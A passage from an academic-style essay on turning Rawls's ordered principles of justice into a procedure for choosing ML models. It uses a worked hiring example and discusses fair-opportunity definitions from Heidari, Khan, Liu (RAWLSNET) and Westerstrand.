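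The priority of liberty applies only where a society's economy, history and institutions make it possible to establish the liberties effectively, which a very poor society may be unable to do. Rawls also assumes, when he applies one of his principles, that society has fully satisfied the earlier ones. In the *Restatement* he declines to consider how far the difference principle holds when they are not fully satisfied. Developers can't avoid that question, because they work in societies that have not fully satisfied the earlier principles.

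### The order as a procedure

A developer who wanted to follow Rawls's order could choose a model like this:

1. Keep only the models whose use is compatible with equal basic liberties.
2. Among those, keep only the models compatible with fair equality of opportunity.
3. Among the models that remain, choose the one under which the worst position is best.

If the developer measures positions by loss, the last step is the worst-group objective over a smaller set:

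$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta_{LO}} \; \max_k \; R_k(\theta)$$

Here $\Theta_{LO}$ contains the models that pass both tests. If it is empty, the developer should not use any of them.

Suppose an employer can screen job applicants with model P or model Q. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Half of group A's applicants and a fifth of group B's are qualified.

| | Model P | Model Q |
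|---|---|---|
| Loss for group A | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Loss for group B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Qualified applicants accepted (A, B) | 90%, 60% | 80%, 78% |
| Unqualified applicants accepted (A, B) | 5%, 12.5% | 5%, 22% |

The worst-group objective selects P, because its largest group loss is 0.18 and Q's is 0.22. ERM also selects P, since both groups have a lower loss under it. But if the employer first excludes any model with a gap of more than 5 points between the two groups' qualified applicants, only Q is left, because P has a gap of 30 points and Q a gap of 2.

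P has the lower loss for group B even though it rejects 40 percent of that group's qualified applicants. Only a fifth of B's applicants are qualified, so these rejections add 0.08 to the group's loss. Under Q, such rejections add only 0.044, but Q wrongly accepts many more of the unqualified majority.

An employer could instead add the gap to the objective as a penalty, but this would not preserve Rawls's order. If the employer minimizes the largest group loss plus the gap, P scores 0.48 and Q scores 0.24. A third model that accepted 90 percent of A's qualified applicants and 75 percent of B's, and made no other mistakes, would have a loss of 0.05 in both groups. It would score 0.20 and beat Q, despite its 15-point gap. With a penalty, enough accuracy can always buy unequal opportunity. (Many people would think the third model is worth it, which is roughly the worry about strict priority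 that Rawls could not settle.)

A fixed limit on the gap is also cruder than Rawls's rule, which allows an inequality of opportunity if it improves the opportunities of the people who have fewer. P fails this test because qualified people in B do better under Q. But a model that accepted 95 percent of qualified people in one group and 82 percent in B would pass when compared with Q, and the 5-point limit would exclude it.

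### Disputes about measuring fair opportunity

The example measures fair opportunity by acceptance rates among qualified applicants, and researchers disagree about whether that is right. In machine learning, "equal opportunity" is the usual name for making these rates equal. Buijsman warns that Rawls meant something much broader that would include, for instance, subsidized tutoring for disadvantaged pupils.

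Buijsman applies fair opportunity to decisions about access to positions, mainly in hiring and education, and the difference principle to most others. On his reading of Rawls, the natural test for hiring is whether social background causally affects the outcome, but developers rarely have good enough causal models to run it. A simpler alternative is to compare acceptance rates among all applicants, assuming that talent is equally common in every group. The rates are 47.5 and 22 percent under P, and 42.5 and 33.2 percent under Q. A 5-point limit on the gap excludes both models.

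Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, use a more general definition of fair opportunity than Joseph and colleagues did, which they take from economics. Let $c$ stand for a person's circumstances, such as family background, and $e$ for everything that may legitimately affect how well they do, which for Rawls means talent and ambition. A policy $\phi$ gives people a distribution of utility $F^\phi$, and it satisfies Rawlsian equality of opportunity if

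$$F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c, e) = F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c', e) \quad \text{for all } c, c' \text{ and } e$$

So people with the same $e$ have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. To apply this to a model, Heidari and colleagues replace $e$ with the benefit a person ought to receive, and measure utility by how far the actual benefit differs from it.

The definition's requirements then depend on who ought to receive what. If the correct label, here "qualified" or "unqualified", determines this, the groups must have equal acceptance rates among the qualified and among the unqualified. Q fails a 5-point limit on the second comparison because it accepts 5 percent of A's unqualified applicants and 22 percent of B's. If everyone ought to receive the same benefit, the definition requires equal acceptance rates overall. Under another set of assumptions, it requires equal accuracy, which would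 favor Model 3 in the earlier example. Heidari and colleagues criticize equal accuracy because it treats a mistake that helps someone, such as too high a salary, the same as one that harms them.

They don't claim that we can use the formula to choose between these assumptions, and they warn that labels may reflect past injustice. For example, if "qualified" means that past managers would have rated a person highly, an employer could satisfy the formula while repeating those managers' prejudices.

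Heidari and colleagues also mention the economist John Roemer's suggestion to make the worst-off group's advantage as large as possible instead of equalizing advantages. This is close to Rawls's exception for inequalities that help people with fewer opportunities. Roemer's suggestion gives maximin a possible place in the second step of the procedure, but as a rule about opportunities. P is the minimax choice for loss, while Q is the minimax choice for the chance that a qualified applicant gets the job.

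Arif Khan and colleagues object that tests at the point of decision come too late. They use Bernard Williams's example of a society where any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. A perfectly accurate contest would leave that advantage in place. Some researchers try to judge candidates on talent and motivation alone, as if everyone had had the same chances to develop. Khan and colleagues reply that employers can't run a workplace with people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. They suggest using some decisions to give people new opportunities. For example, a law firm could set a minimum qualification, choose by lottery among the applicants who meet it, and train the people it hires.

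RAWLSNET, the system by Liu and colleagues, addresses the timing problem by changing decisions made before hiring, such as college admissions. It doesn't change hiring itself, so employers can still choose the best-qualified applicant. Under this approach, equal acceptance rates may be the wrong target because they can leave people with unequal chances of a good job. Suppose that among equally talented people, someone from a poor family without a college degree has a 20 percent chance of a good job. College adds 40 percentage points to anyone's chance, and a rich family adds 20. If a college admits 80 percent of the rich applicants and 78 percent of the poor ones, the rich applicants have a 72 percent chance of a good job and the poor ones about 51 percent. If it admits 40 percent of the rich and 90 percent of the poor, both groups have a 56 percent chance.

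A 5-point limit on the admissions gap would rule out the policy that equalizes job prospects. But to use RAWLSNET for advice, a college needs to know how talent is distributed among its applicants, and it would have to infer this from other data or ask experts for an estimate. Full equality may also be impossible when there are too few good jobs.

### Liberties and the loss function

Equal liberties are even harder to turn into a condition on a model. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a hiring system that does not use disability as an input but uses social media for background checks. It might use applicants' group memberships or their posts about disability to infer that they are disabled. Applicants would then have a reason to leave those groups and stop posting. Khan and colleagues argue that such a system could meet a statistical standard of fairness and still violate freedom of speech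 and association.

The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ can't measure this, because it compares a prediction with the correct answer for one recorded case. Posts that people decided not to write are missing from the records. The loss is also the same whether or not the employer had permission to collect the data. Due process raises a similar difficulty. Two courts could use the same risk score with the same error rates, and every group loss would be the same in both, even if only one court let defendants see and challenge the score.

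Developers can build some protections into training, such as leaving out social media data or using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. These measures restrict which models the developer considers, so they belong in the first step of the procedure. A developer who instead added a penalty for privacy violations to the loss would accept violations whenever the gain in accuracy was large enough.

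### Guidelines in Rawls's order

Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, proposes three guidelines for organizations that develop or use AI, and ranks them as Rawls ranked his principles:

1. Developers and deployers must make sure that a system does not threaten anyone's basic liberties.
2. A system must not harm people's opportunities to seek income and wealth. An organization that uses AI in recruitment, performance evaluation or access to education must also correct for bias and explain the outcomes, and if it can't, it must not use AI there.
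3. Any inequalities that a system affects must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Westerstrand would rule out mass surveillance, and so the city's cameras, even if it benefited the least advantaged. But liberties can conflict, since cameras may prevent assaults and freedom from assault is also on Rawls's list. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes Rawls's answer that restrictions on liberty are acceptable only as far as they are "necessary to prepare the way" for a time without them. That may justify cameras in an emergency, but it gives little support to a permanent network against ordinary crime.

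The conditions for using AI in hiring are also strict, and Westerstrand thinks current data make them nearly impossible to meet. One objection is that human recruiters are biased too. Westerstrand replies that recruiters ought to follow the same principle, so their failure can't justify a lower standard for AI. That is a fair point about what justice requires, but an employer still needs some way to choose among applicants. If its recruiters are more biased than the model, banning the model leaves disadvantaged applicants with worse opportunities.

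Westerstrand's third guideline also requires more than minimax training. A bank's lending model could respect liberties and avoid bias and still fail the guideline if it mainly benefited shareholders and did nothing for the least advantaged.

### Leaving liberties and opportunity to the law

Developers could reply that they need to apply only the difference principle, because constitutions, courts and anti-discrimination laws already protect liberties and opportunity. This fits Rawls's view that institutions should bear most of the responsibility for justice, but it works only if the surrounding society is just, which Rigobon assumed but doubted. Where poor children go to worse schools and no law stops employers from screening applicants' posts, institutions have not secured the liberties and opportunity that the developer takes for granted.

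Westerstrand rejects this division of labor and applies the principles to every organization that provides or uses AI, whether private, public or nonprofit. One of the reasons is that these organizations profoundly affect people's lives. (This is a broader reading than Rawls's own restriction to the basic structure.)

The reply has a different problem in a just society. If the law has done everything Rawls asks of it, taxes and transfers already provide for the least advantaged, and the developer has no principle left to apply. To defend worst-group training this way, a developer would have to explain why institutions should protect liberties and opportunity but leave companies to provide for the least advantaged.

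### Applying only part of the theory

A more modest reply is that worst-group training may still be better than minimizing average loss, even if it follows only part of Rawls's theory. This seems right for autocomplete, because no job or legal right depends on the choice between Model 1 and Model 2. If the developer handles people's messages properly, liberties and fair opportunity give little reason to exclude either model, and Model 2 can be preferred because it halves group B's loss.

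However, Lundgard warns that a principle meant for one set of social conditions can have unintended consequences in another. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a similar result, the theory of the second best. If one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

This can happen in the hiring example. In the original table, ERM and the worst-group objective both select P. Now suppose P accepts 25 percent of group A's unqualified applicants instead of 5 percent. A's loss under P rises to 0.175, but the largest group loss is still 0.18, so the worst-group objective still selects P. ERM now selects Q as long as B makes up less than about 56 percent of applicants. In that case, an employer who ignored Rawls and minimized average loss would choose Q, which passes the 5-point limit, while one who adopted only his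 last principle would choose P, which fails it.
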